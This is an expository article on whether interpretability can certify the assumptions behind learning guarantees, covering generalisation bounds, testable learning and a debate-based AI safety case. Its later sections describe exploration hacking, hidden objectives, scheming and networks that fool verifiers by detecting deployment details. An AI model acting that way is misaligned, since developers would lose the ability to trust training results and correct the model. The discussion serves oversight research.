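# Using interpretability to certify the assumptions behind learning-theoretic guarantees

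## What a learning guarantee assumes and what inspection could add

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new cases. Its main results are guarantees, which are proved statements that a learned system's error, or some other loss, stays below a stated level. Every guarantee rests on premises, which are conditions that the proof assumes but does not establish. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger and more experimental field. Its practitioners try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers that pass through it as it processes an input). A claim about what the network computes is called a reading.

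Inspecting a network might verify a premise that a learning guarantee now assumes. If a guarantee holds only for networks without some dangerous property, and inspection can tell whether a particular network has that property, nobody would have to take the premise on trust. The inspection result must support a certificate, which is the output of a procedure that declares a premise true of a particular model or data set, with a known chance of being wrong.

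Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks generalise better than classical theories can guarantee or explain. Inspection need not fill this gap everywhere, because there is already a method that takes less work for measuring how often a learned system errs on ordinary inputs, which is the most common question about such a system.

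### Error, hypothesis class and sampling

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces the vocabulary of learning theory with the example of a university that wants to predict, from a student's average homework grade, whether the student will pass the final exam. The prediction rule predicts a pass if the grade is above a threshold and a fail if it is below. Each possible threshold is a hypothesis, and the learning algorithm chooses one from a set called the hypothesis class, written H. With whole-number thresholds from 0 to 100, H has 101 members. The training error is the share of last year's students whom the chosen threshold misclassifies. The true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new student, which nobody can observe directly. The generalisation error is the gap between the two, though some writers use that name for the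 true error itself.

The standard assumption about the data, independent sampling, is that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. A file of 500 student records made by copying 50 records ten times violates independence and provides only as much evidence as the original 50. The same-distribution assumption can fail separately, which is called distribution shift. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically even though both are in English. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution.

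The size of the class matters because a learning algorithm selects a rule by how well it fits the sample, and in a larger class a poor rule is more likely to fit well by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are many candidates and most are poor, a poor archer will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen. His extreme example is predicting from a student's identity number whether their birthday falls on an even day. There are 2n students, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" or "odd" to their numbers. After n records, some rule in the class always fits perfectly, so its training error is zero. Its predictions for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than guesses, so its true error is at least a quarter.

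### The bound for a finite class

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For one function, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the probability that its error on n independent examples falls below its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). This bound does not cover a function that an algorithm chose because it did well on those examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that each function has its own collection of misleading data sets, and that Hoeffding's inequality limits the size of each collection but does not identify the data sets in it. An algorithm that chooses a function after seeing the data could therefore always choose one for which that data set is misleading.

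The remedy is to pay for all the functions at once. Adding up the failure probabilities over the class gives at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε yields the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in H simultaneously,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For a class of 2^100 functions (as many as 100 binary digits can specify), n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.0037, and the square root of that, about 0.061, is the margin between training error and true error. With probability at least 99% over the draw of the sample, a rule that gets 2% of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most about 8.1%. The margin grows slowly with the size of the class because it depends on the logarithm, so squaring the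 size to 2^200 raises the margin only to 0.085. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ln|H| as the penalty for searching over the class.

For neural networks, the margin is usually too large to be useful. A modest network with a million 16-bit weights belongs to a class of up to 2^16,000,000 functions, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 23.5. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but what theorists call vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error rate.

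### The same question put to a test set

A finished network can also be measured on 10,000 examples that played no part in training. Because the network was chosen before the test, the proof has to cover only one function. The ln|H| term disappears, and the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), about 0.015 for δ = 0.01. This result requires no assumption about the class, the architecture or the training method, so it holds for a network with a trillion weights as well as for a threshold on homework grades.

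This rule does require fresh examples. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) cautions that it is not automatically valid when the same sample is used to both fit and evaluate a classifier, and Seldin adds that calling data a test set does not protect against overfitting. A team that compares a thousand finished models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best has searched a class of a thousand, so its margin rises to 0.024. Research groups that publish their best results on a shared public data set are also selecting among models, but without counting how many were tried, which is why Seldin considers many popular data sets heavily overfitted.

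Inspection could in principle make the finite-class bound informative. The bound covers every member of H, however the algorithm reached it. If someone listed 2^100 simple functions before seeing the data, and an inspector later established that the million-weight network computes one of them, the margin would fall from 23.5 to 0.061. Establishing that would take impressive reverse engineering, and the margin would still be four times as large as the one from an afternoon of testing. Inspection is therefore unnecessary for guaranteeing average accuracy on in-distribution inputs.

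### Realisability and regret

Guarantees for systems that act rely heavily on two more ideas. Realisability is the premise that the truth lies in the hypothesis class. In the homework example, it means that some threshold sorts every student correctly, which is false if a student with excellent grades falls ill on exam day. In a Bayesian setting, the corresponding premise is that the learner's prior gives the truth a probability above zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a version for an agent that can consult a mentor, in which the agent's class must contain a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches the mentor's action at every step.

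When the premise holds, an algorithm can always find a function with no training errors, and the proof only has to rule out bad functions that happened to make no mistake on the sample. The margin then becomes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which for the numbers above is 0.0074 instead of 0.061. The gain varies more in sequential problems. *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* (2012) gives an algorithm that exploits realisability and has the same worst case as algorithms that do not. The paper also constructs cases in which the algorithm's total excess loss stays of order ln(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate functions, while the excess loss of any method that ignores the extra structure grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

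That excess loss is usually called regret, and it equals a learner's total loss over time minus the loss of the best policy in some comparison set. Suppose a clinic treats 200 patients in sequence, choosing between two drugs and learning as it goes, and 70 patients fail to recover. If giving everyone the better drug would have left 50 uncured, the clinic's regret is 20. Because regret is relative to the comparison set, the clinic would have had zero regret if both drugs were useless, even though no patient was cured. Many proofs also require realisability, the assumption that the true model lies in a known class. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024), for instance, assumes this of the teacher's model, and its regret bound grows with the logarithm of the class's size.

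A learner with low regret can still make disastrous individual errors. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 1% a round, but it could consist of a hundred complete failures. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that online training, in which a system keeps learning from the inputs it receives, has this limitation because the resulting bound covers only the average case. In some environments, a single mistake can permanently ruin the average too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a pair of worlds in which one first action leads to reward forever and the other to none forever, with the two actions swapped between the worlds. A learner that does not know which world it is in has no safe way to find out. Regret guarantees for general environments therefore also have to assume that mistakes are recoverable.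 Examining the learner could not establish this, because it is a fact about the world.

### Where a test set runs out

Shifted inputs are the plainest case of a guarantee's assumptions failing. AISI's agenda starts from the observation that training data fix behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on that slice but differ elsewhere. A test set from the same source can't reveal those differences. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that many safety failures come from incorrect behaviour under distribution shift, and that such shift is inevitable in general settings. Deployment can also cause shift. In Seldin's example, a program predicts congestion on a network link, and its predictions stop being true once engineers use them to reroute traffic.

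If a network makes no errors on 10,000 fresh examples, we can be 99% confident that its error rate is below about 0.00046. At a million uses a day, that still allows about 460 failures daily. If a particular phrase triggers a fault once in ten million inputs, the test has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. The guarantee is even weaker when some errors cost far more than others. Seldin describes a fire alarm where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality needs losses between 0 and 1, so we have to divide by the largest loss. A margin of 0.015 on that scale is about 45,500 kroner per prediction.

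Testing also needs graders who know the right answers. According to AISI's agenda, people cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation a system might meet. If graders wrongly approve one answer in twenty, the true error rate can be five percentage points higher than the measured rate, and a larger sample will not reduce that part of the gap.

Inspection is attractive in all of these cases because the weights are the same for every input, so a fact about them may hold beyond the sampled inputs. Whether anyone can extract the right kind of facts is a separate question.

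### Three premises that inspection might establish

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that ordinary testing does not reveal. The assumption that a model has none matters mainly for regret bounds on systems still in training, because these bounds describe a learner that moves towards whatever lowers its loss. A model with a hidden objective might avoid strategies that would earn it more reward, and training would then settle on a different outcome from the one the proof requires. Similarly, AISI points out that when the proof for an oversight scheme describes an equilibrium, the guarantee holds only if training converges sufficiently.

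A test-set bound assumes nothing about a model's goals, so a hidden objective can threaten it only indirectly. A model that behaves well under test and badly in use must be responding to some difference between the two. Either the inputs have shifted, or the cue that triggers the bad behavior is too rare to appear in the test sample. The test has both weaknesses even when the model has no hidden objective.

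Stability under shift is the premise that a network keeps the same rule when its inputs change. Carrying an error rate over from one distribution to another requires this premise or something close to it. Classical bounds don't need it because they assume that the distribution stays fixed. The premise is about which rule the weights implement on unfamiliar inputs, but a guarantee that uses it also depends on the world. If the university makes its exam harder, the old threshold stays the same but produces more errors. Inspecting the network could show that it keeps the same rule, but someone would still have to argue that the rule is right for the new conditions.

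The finite-class bound and related bounds that reward short descriptions assume that the model belongs to a benign class, meaning a small or simple one. This assumption also concerns the model, but Seldin stresses that any preference among hypotheses must be independent of the sample. An inspector therefore proves nothing by studying a trained network, finding it simple, and only then defining a class of simple functions that contains it. Realisability looks similar but is a different sort of claim, because it relates the class to the world, and a network can be simple even when the truth is complicated. Independent sampling is a property of the data and should be checked there.

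### Guarantees about procedures and guarantees about models

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound as one that holds for every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training sample. The 99% in the finite-class bound therefore describes how often the inequality would hold if the procedure were repeated many times with new data. It does not describe the single network that a developer is about to release, for which the inequality is either true or false.

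Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pursue the other kind of guarantee. They use the weights of one specific network to prove a lower bound on its average score over a stated distribution of inputs. The bound does not depend on a random training sample, so it has no failure probability δ, although a person still has to specify the distribution. The test-set bound falls in between, since it concerns one particular network but keeps a δ because the test sample is random. Inspection can help most with guarantees about particular models, because it always examines one set of weights. Extending its findings to the next training run requires evidence that the next network works in the same way.

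### The tools of inspection

Under the working definition that Simon and colleagues report, a feature is a variable in the network's internal computation that the network's activations encode, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a bracket is still open. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that transforms and combines features to carry out part of the task. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that had to output the largest of four numbers. In each transformer, one circuit directs attention towards larger numbers and another copies whichever number receives the attention.

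A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, those activations contain the information needed to do so, but the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The experimenter removes or overwrites the component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures the change in performance. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention computation that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, which is good evidence that these networks do not rely on order. Ordinary ablation provides evidence only about the inputs tested. A stricter version, pessimal ablation, sets every part that the interpretation leaves unexplained to the values that hurt performance most, and the remaining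 accuracy is a proved lower bound on the original network's accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable feature, which would give them a list of candidate features without having to guess in advance what to probe for. The part of the vector that the approximation misses may also matter.

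These tools have produced striking results, but Simon and colleagues judge that mechanistic interpretability is still largely qualitative and has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. This is a particular obstacle for certificates, which need a miss rate (the probability that inspection passes a model for which the premise is false) and a false-alarm rate (the probability that it rejects a model for which the premise is true). For premises about data, computer scientists have built tests with proved properties of this kind, called soundness and completeness.

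## Testing a learner's assumptions about its data

The tests came from a problem about halfspaces, which are rules that multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The university in the homework example could use a halfspace to predict exam results from thirty features instead of one average. Since some students fall ill on exam day, no halfspace will be right about everyone. The goal in agnostic learning is therefore a rule whose true error is at most opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace.

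Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) point out in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* that no known algorithm does this in less than exponential time for arbitrary inputs. The task becomes much easier if the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every feature independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and a user with real data has to decide whether to believe it.

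### Why the obvious checks fail

No finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) shows this with a distribution that picks at random from ten billion fixed points, themselves drawn from a Gaussian. In total variation distance, the usual measure, this distribution is as far from a Gaussian as possible. But a sample of 10,000 from it has only about a 0.5% chance of containing the same point twice, and a sample without repeats looks exactly like Gaussian data. A test exists for the assumption that all combinations of n yes-or-no features are equally likely, but its sample size grows as 2^(n/2), which is about 10^15 examples for 100 features.

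Testing the rule on fresh data doesn't show whether the learner met its guarantee either. Suppose the learner aims for ε = 0.01 and its rule has an error of 0.25 on new examples. The data may be Gaussian, as assumed, and every halfspace may have an error of at least 0.24, in which case the learner met its guarantee. Or perhaps some halfspace is almost perfect, and the learner missed it because the data were not Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan observe that the error rate alone cannot separate these cases. A test set measures only the rule's own error, whereas the opt + ε guarantee, like a regret bound, compares the rule with the best alternative.

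### The tester-learner pair

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's solution is to design the test and the learner together. The tester examines the data and answers yes or no, and the pair has to meet two conditions:

- **Soundness** (their own word is composability). For every distribution of labelled examples, if the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, then the learner achieves error opt + ε with high probability.
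- **Completeness.** If the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

A tester can trivially satisfy soundness alone by always rejecting, or completeness alone by always accepting. The fractions in the two conditions can be modest because repeating the test on fresh samples and taking the majority result reduces the error. If the tester wrongly accepts a bad distribution a quarter of the time, a majority of 25 runs will accept it less than 0.4% of the time.

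Soundness limits how often the test accepts a data set and the learner fails on it, but it doesn't limit the share of accepted data sets on which the learner fails. If a thousand data sets all violate the premise badly and the test accepts 1% of them, it issues ten certificates, and all ten are wrong.

### Matching moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester for halfspaces uses moments, which are averages of products of features. For a standard Gaussian, the average of x is 0, of x² is 1, of x³ is 0 and of x⁴ is 3, and similar formulas give the averages of products of different features.

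1. Estimate how often each feature exceeds a large cutoff, and reject if any does so too often.
2. Draw a fresh sample and discard examples beyond the cutoff, so that a few extreme values cannot distort the averages.
3. Compute every moment up to some degree Δ, and reject if any differs from its Gaussian value by more than a tiny tolerance.
4. Otherwise accept. The learner then fits a polynomial to the labels, minimising the average absolute error, and turns it into a yes-or-no rule.

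A halfspace jumps from one answer to the other at its threshold, but a polynomial changes smoothly, so it approximates the halfspace poorly there. It may also take huge values far from the centre. These errors don't matter if few inputs fall in either region. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if the moments match, only a small share of the data can lie in a narrow band or far from the centre in any direction. So some polynomial approximates the best halfspace well, and the regression in step 4 finds one that does about as well.

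Their running time and sample size are both n^Õ(1/ε⁴), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Gollakota and colleagues reduced this to n^Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best known learner that relies on the premise without checking it. Asymptotically, then, checking adds almost nothing to the running time or sample size. But nobody could run the test at ε = 0.1, even with only ten features, because the improved bound is already 10^100 before the hidden factors, and the original method requires moments up to degree 281,000.

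### Why the premise need not be true

A distribution that takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian. A tester that checked only those moments would accept it, even though it takes only three values. Checking the sixth moment would rule it out, because it is 9 for this distribution and 15 for the standard Gaussian. But however many moments the tester checks, some discrete distribution with more values will match them all.

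The acceptance is harmless as long as the conclusion still follows. Gollakota and colleagues use what they call sandwiching polynomials to explain when it does. Suppose a function f lies everywhere between two low-degree polynomials whose averages under the Gaussian are close. Moments determine the average of any polynomial, so if another distribution's moments closely match the Gaussian's, the averages of the two polynomials barely change, and the average of f still lies between them. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a learner can use this for any class whose members all have such polynomials with suitably small coefficients.

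Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, turn the idea into a measure of distance. The fooling distance between two distributions, relative to a class of yes-or-no functions, is the largest difference in average value that any function in the class has between them. Total variation distance is the special case in which the class contains every function. With a restricted class, the number of samples needed to check the distance is at most proportional to d/ε², where d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its richness, though the computation may still be slow. For halfspaces on 100 features, d is 101, so with ε = 0.1 the bound is about 10,000 times a constant, compared with 10^15 for the unrestricted check.

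The premise worth certifying is that the data resemble a Gaussian in the respects that the proof uses. This is weaker than the premise that the data are Gaussian, under which a test fails whenever it accepts non-Gaussian data.

Testing even the weaker premise can take a lot of resources, and the amount depends on what the learner is trying to learn. The first column of resource requirements below is for a learner that assumes its premise without testing it, and Ω marks a lower bound up to constants.

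| Functions to learn | Premise about inputs | Learner alone | Tester and learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) | at least 2^Ω(n) |
| Monotone functions | uniform on binary strings | 2^Õ(√n/ε²) | at least 2^Ω(n) |

The lower bound for convex sets uses an impostor like the one with ten billion points. In many dimensions, almost none of the points lie inside the shape spanned by the others, so almost any subset can be enclosed in a convex set that excludes the rest. A learner that has seen a small fraction of the points therefore cannot predict the labels of the others. The tester should reject the impostor and must accept a true Gaussian, but it needs exponentially many examples to distinguish them. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan conclude that no general method converts a learner that relies on an assumption into one that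 checks it efficiently.

### When the inputs change

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) drops the assumption that the learner is trained and tested on the same distribution. The learner gets labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from a target distribution. Older bounds on the target error include a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, but the known algorithms for computing that distance take exponential time even for halfspaces. In the paper's model, the learner either rejects the target or outputs a rule. Soundness requires that, for any target, with high probability, any rule the learner outputs has error at most ε on that target. Completeness requires the learner to output a rule when the source and target have the same distribution of inputs.

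To illustrate one of their methods, suppose there are two features and the labelled data fix a boundary line through the origin to within one degree either way. The remaining candidate rules disagree only inside two thin wedges, which together span 4 of the 360 degrees and hold about 1.1% of Gaussian inputs. The learner counts the target points in the wedges. If 1.5% of them are there, the learned rule errs on at most about 1.5% of the target, even if the target looks nothing like the source. If 30% are there, the learner rejects. This method can fail for general halfspaces, whose boundary need not pass through the origin, so they combine it with a moment test to get a running time of d^O(log 1/ε) for d features.

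The wedge argument requires one halfspace that labels both source and target correctly. When none does, the achievable error depends on λ, the smallest combined error on source and target of any single rule in the class. Suppose the university raises the homework average that students need to pass from 50 to 60, and 15% of students fall in between. Any single threshold has error rates on the two years that add up to at least 15%, so λ is 0.15. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of order λ is unavoidable. The learner cannot estimate λ because it has no target labels. If the distribution of homework grades has not changed, the test accepts, even though the threshold learned from the first year mislabels about 15% of students in the second.

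Completeness as first defined is also rather weak, since two real distributions are never exactly equal, so a learner that rejected every real target would satisfy it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies a tolerant version, in which the learner must accept whenever the two input distributions are close. Its main algorithm also abstains on single inputs instead of rejecting the whole target. It searches for regions that are much more common in the target than in the training data, removes the points there, and repeats.

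Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the training distribution is arbitrary, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole targets yields an efficient one for rejecting individual points, even though the latter looks much harder. Rejecting points was already known to be as hard as a long-standing open problem, even for halfspaces, so rejecting whole targets is too, and efficient methods need some assumption about the training data. For halfspaces, they also show how to avoid this difficulty if the learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

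Neither kind of test examines a trained network. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to functions that networks can compute, but its algorithm outputs a polynomial that it has fitted itself. All these methods also need a sample from the target distribution, which a developer rarely has before release. Reading a network's weights could help by removing that need.

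### The same demands on a test of weights

The closest existing template tests whether a function has a given property. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies testers that can query a function on inputs of their choice and also receive labelled samples from an unknown distribution. The tester accepts, rejects or abstains. It must not reject a function that has the property, and must not accept one that differs from every such function on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It may abstain only if the distribution is outside the family it was designed for. A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), calls algorithms of this general kind "self-certifying".

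Anyone who holds a network can query it, so a tester that relies on queries could in principle check whether the network belongs to a simple class. For conjunctions, which are true only if every condition on a list holds, Chen and colleagues' tester needs about 1/ε queries regardless of the number of features, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which it tolerates exceptions. Suppose a network behaves like a conjunction except on one input in ten million. The tester must reject it only if ε is below one in ten million, which takes about ten million queries, and a test set has the same limit. To do better, an interpretability method would have to find the exception by reading the weights rather than by coming across it by chance.

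A test that inspects a network's weights would be sound if, for every possible setting of the weights, acceptance implied the conclusion of the guarantee. This includes networks built to deceive the inspector, just as the proofs for data testers cover distributions that pass the test but violate the assumption. It is also unclear where a failure probability would come from. A data tester's failure probability δ comes from the random sample, and drawing more samples can reduce it. The weights are fixed, so a deterministic inspection that misses a fault once will miss it on every repetition. Researchers could measure a miss rate on a collection of networks with known faults, but applying that rate to a new network requires a further assumption.

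The alternative is proof, which the field of neural network verification attempts for narrow properties, such as whether small changes to an image can alter its label. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no verifier can be sound, complete and run in polynomial time for all networks of a common type, even after random noise is added to every weight. A verifier can give up completeness and stay sound, but it will then reject some networks that have the property. The proof must also apply to the system as it actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that misled every verifier they tested by detecting details of the deployment environment, such as the order in which a machine adds numbers. Programming errors can also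 make a verifier unsound. In one experiment in *SoundnessBench* (2024), a leading verifier passed every instance that it should have been unable to verify, under each of five random seeds.

Interpretability does not meet the soundness half of the definition for hidden objectives or for stability under distribution shift, because no theorem connects a clean probe result or a tidy list of features to the conclusion of a learning guarantee. Pessimal ablation does have such a theorem, but it only proves accuracy on a stated distribution. Completeness is also a problem, because nobody can yet write down a language model that is known to have no hidden objective and check that the tester accepts it, as a mathematician can with the Gaussian distribution.

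Theorists were able to build the data testers once they stopped trying to verify the whole assumption and instead identified which of its consequences the proof used. The same approach may work for a model's weights. For example, a regret proof might need only that training does not leave much better strategies untried, whatever goals the model has.

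## A regret bound for a research agent trained by debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by AISI researchers Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), outlines a safety case built around a premise of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The researchers call the paper a sketch because the details are hypothetical and some of the evidence does not exist yet.

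### An agent in a sealed datacentre

Developers send the agent a question about AI research that would take a person roughly 5 to 15 days to answer. The agent works on it for a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and may use the machines there freely. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises developers but cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues leave that copy to a separate argument because it poses different risks, such as persuasion and misleading advice.

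Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent is slightly better than people at research, so developers cannot reliably grade its papers. Debate is a proposed way around this problem, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who won, and reinforcement learning makes the winning behaviour more likely. In the version they consider, a "prover" splits its conclusion into subclaims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The process is then repeated on a single subclaim, and so on, until the remaining question is small enough to judge. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement.

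If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the argument is five levels deep, it has 100,000 endpoints, and a single debate reaches only one of them. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about who has the better position, even though it follows only one line of play. They conjecture that judging every endpoint would give mostly correct answers, and debate should give the same answers with far less work.

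Under older debate rules, a dishonest debater can force a draw by offering an argument whose flaw neither side has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues believe that the prover-estimator rules make this a losing strategy, provided that small changes in the probabilities do not alter the outcome of the whole argument. If that condition fails, the procedure returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

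### The four claims

A developer who wanted to rely on this argument would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training stops the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher level, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

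In an equilibrium, neither debater can raise its expected reward by changing its policy. The error rate ε′ at equilibrium would come from a theorem about the debate rules and evidence that the judge is good enough. The judge's random mistakes should average out over many debates, but systematic ones will not, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Even a judge that looks accurate may not be enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimising the policy changes the inputs on which the reward model has to be right.

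With online training, the debates continue after release. Every action the agent takes in the datacentre is the subject of a debate, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. For the final paper, they use a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate and the debates were independent, it would have only a 0.03% chance of passing five. But all five use the same model, so a falsehood that exploits a blind spot in that model could pass them all.

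### The bound term by term

Buhl and colleagues put the result of the whole argument in a footnote, as a regret bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The regret bound limits how much worse the agent does in total than an aligned model would. T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the largest loss that any single decision can cause. The delay k is the number of decisions made before training catches up with what has happened, and ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium.

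The term ρk√T comes from *Low Stakes Alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people don't need to care much about any small number of decisions, which in the formula means that ρk is small compared with everything at stake. A situation that is low-stakes in this sense can still be harmful, because a society could deteriorate through a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

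A decision can have consequences much later, so Christiano measures the loss from each decision by comparing what would follow from the agent's choice with what would follow from an aligned model's choice. In both cases, he assumes that an aligned model makes every later decision. If the agent deletes a file at decision 40 and this ruins an experiment at decision 900, the loss counts against decision 40. The total regret is then the sum of the losses from single decisions, and a learning algorithm can work on the decisions one at a time.

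The square root comes from a standard proof about gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. At each step the learner shifts its weights w a little in the direction that most reduces the current loss. Write g for the gradient of the loss, η for the step size and w* for the best fixed weights. Then

|w_new − w*|² = |w − w*|² − 2η g·(w − w*) + η²|g|².

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), then g·(w − w*) is at least as large as the learner's excess loss on that step. So a step with a large excess loss brings the weights closer to w*. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, which limits how many such steps there can be. If the weights start at distance 1 from w* and the gradients have length at most 1, summing over T steps bounds the total regret by 1/(2η) + ηT/2. For T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the bound is 50 + 50 = 100, the square root of T.

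Christiano analyzes the case in which the model learns from each decision before making the next, and expects longer delays to behave similarly. With k = 10, a mistake can recur ten times before the model learns from it, and the bound allows ten times as much regret. This analysis assumes a perfect training objective. Debate is an imperfect objective, so the bound also includes the term ρε′T. If a fraction ε′ of decisions stay wrong even at equilibrium and each adds at most ρ to the regret, together they add at most ρε′T.

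The formula leaves out constant factors. Setting them to 1, with ρ = 1 and k = 10, gives these totals:

| Decisions (T) | Residual error (ε′) | ρk√T | ρε′T | Total | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 210,000 | 0.21 |

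Over a long deployment, the regret from learning becomes negligible per decision, but the residual error remains, so the regret per decision approaches ρε′. The value of the bound then depends almost entirely on whether ε′ is right. For deployments of fewer than 100 decisions the bound is vacuous, because ρk√T alone exceeds the loss from failing every time.

### Where the exploration guarantee enters

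The theorem about debate gives an error rate for models at a global equilibrium, so a developer has to show that training reached one. Buhl and colleagues split this into three parts. First, the developer should prove that there is an equilibrium that models with realistic computing power can play. Second, the developer should use the training record to show that reward has levelled off and that the outputs look reasonable, which suggests that training has converged. Third, the developer must argue that training converged to the global equilibrium and not just to a point where no small change helps.

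This last part can fail because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries. Suppose a debater could win many debates with a certain counterargument but almost never uses it. The counterargument may then never appear in training, and reward would still level off. A model is exploration hacking if it holds back such strategies so that training will not reinforce them. An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not passing up much higher reward in this way.

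Without that evidence, a developer can't justify any particular value of ε′. Suppose the theorem guarantees an error rate of 1% at equilibrium, but the model has stopped short of equilibrium and is wrong 20% of the time. The developer will report a regret bound of 1,100 when the correct bound is 3,000. The argument doesn't limit the error to 20% either, and if ε′ could be as high as 1, then ρε′T is 10,000, the loss from getting every decision completely wrong. The developer can't use a test set to measure ε′ because there are no reliable graders.

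The square-root term is also undermined, because the agent still learns from its own behaviour during deployment. A model that avoided good strategies in training could keep avoiding them, and retraining would not correct this.

Exploration hacking is not the only thing that could keep training away from the equilibrium. Training could also get stuck through bad luck, with no strategy on the model's part, and Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this. A very capable model might also use knowledge of the training process to steer its own updates, but they assume their agent is not capable enough. They admit they chose exploration hacking as the main danger mostly on a hunch.

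A developer could instead look directly for scheming, which is roughly when a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. Buhl and colleagues prefer the exploration guarantee because scheming is hard to define. If the reward is mostly trustworthy, they need to show only that the model is not giving up much of it. In a forum post about the paper, UK AISI's alignment team adds that progress may be easier when the problem is treated as ordinary reward optimisation.

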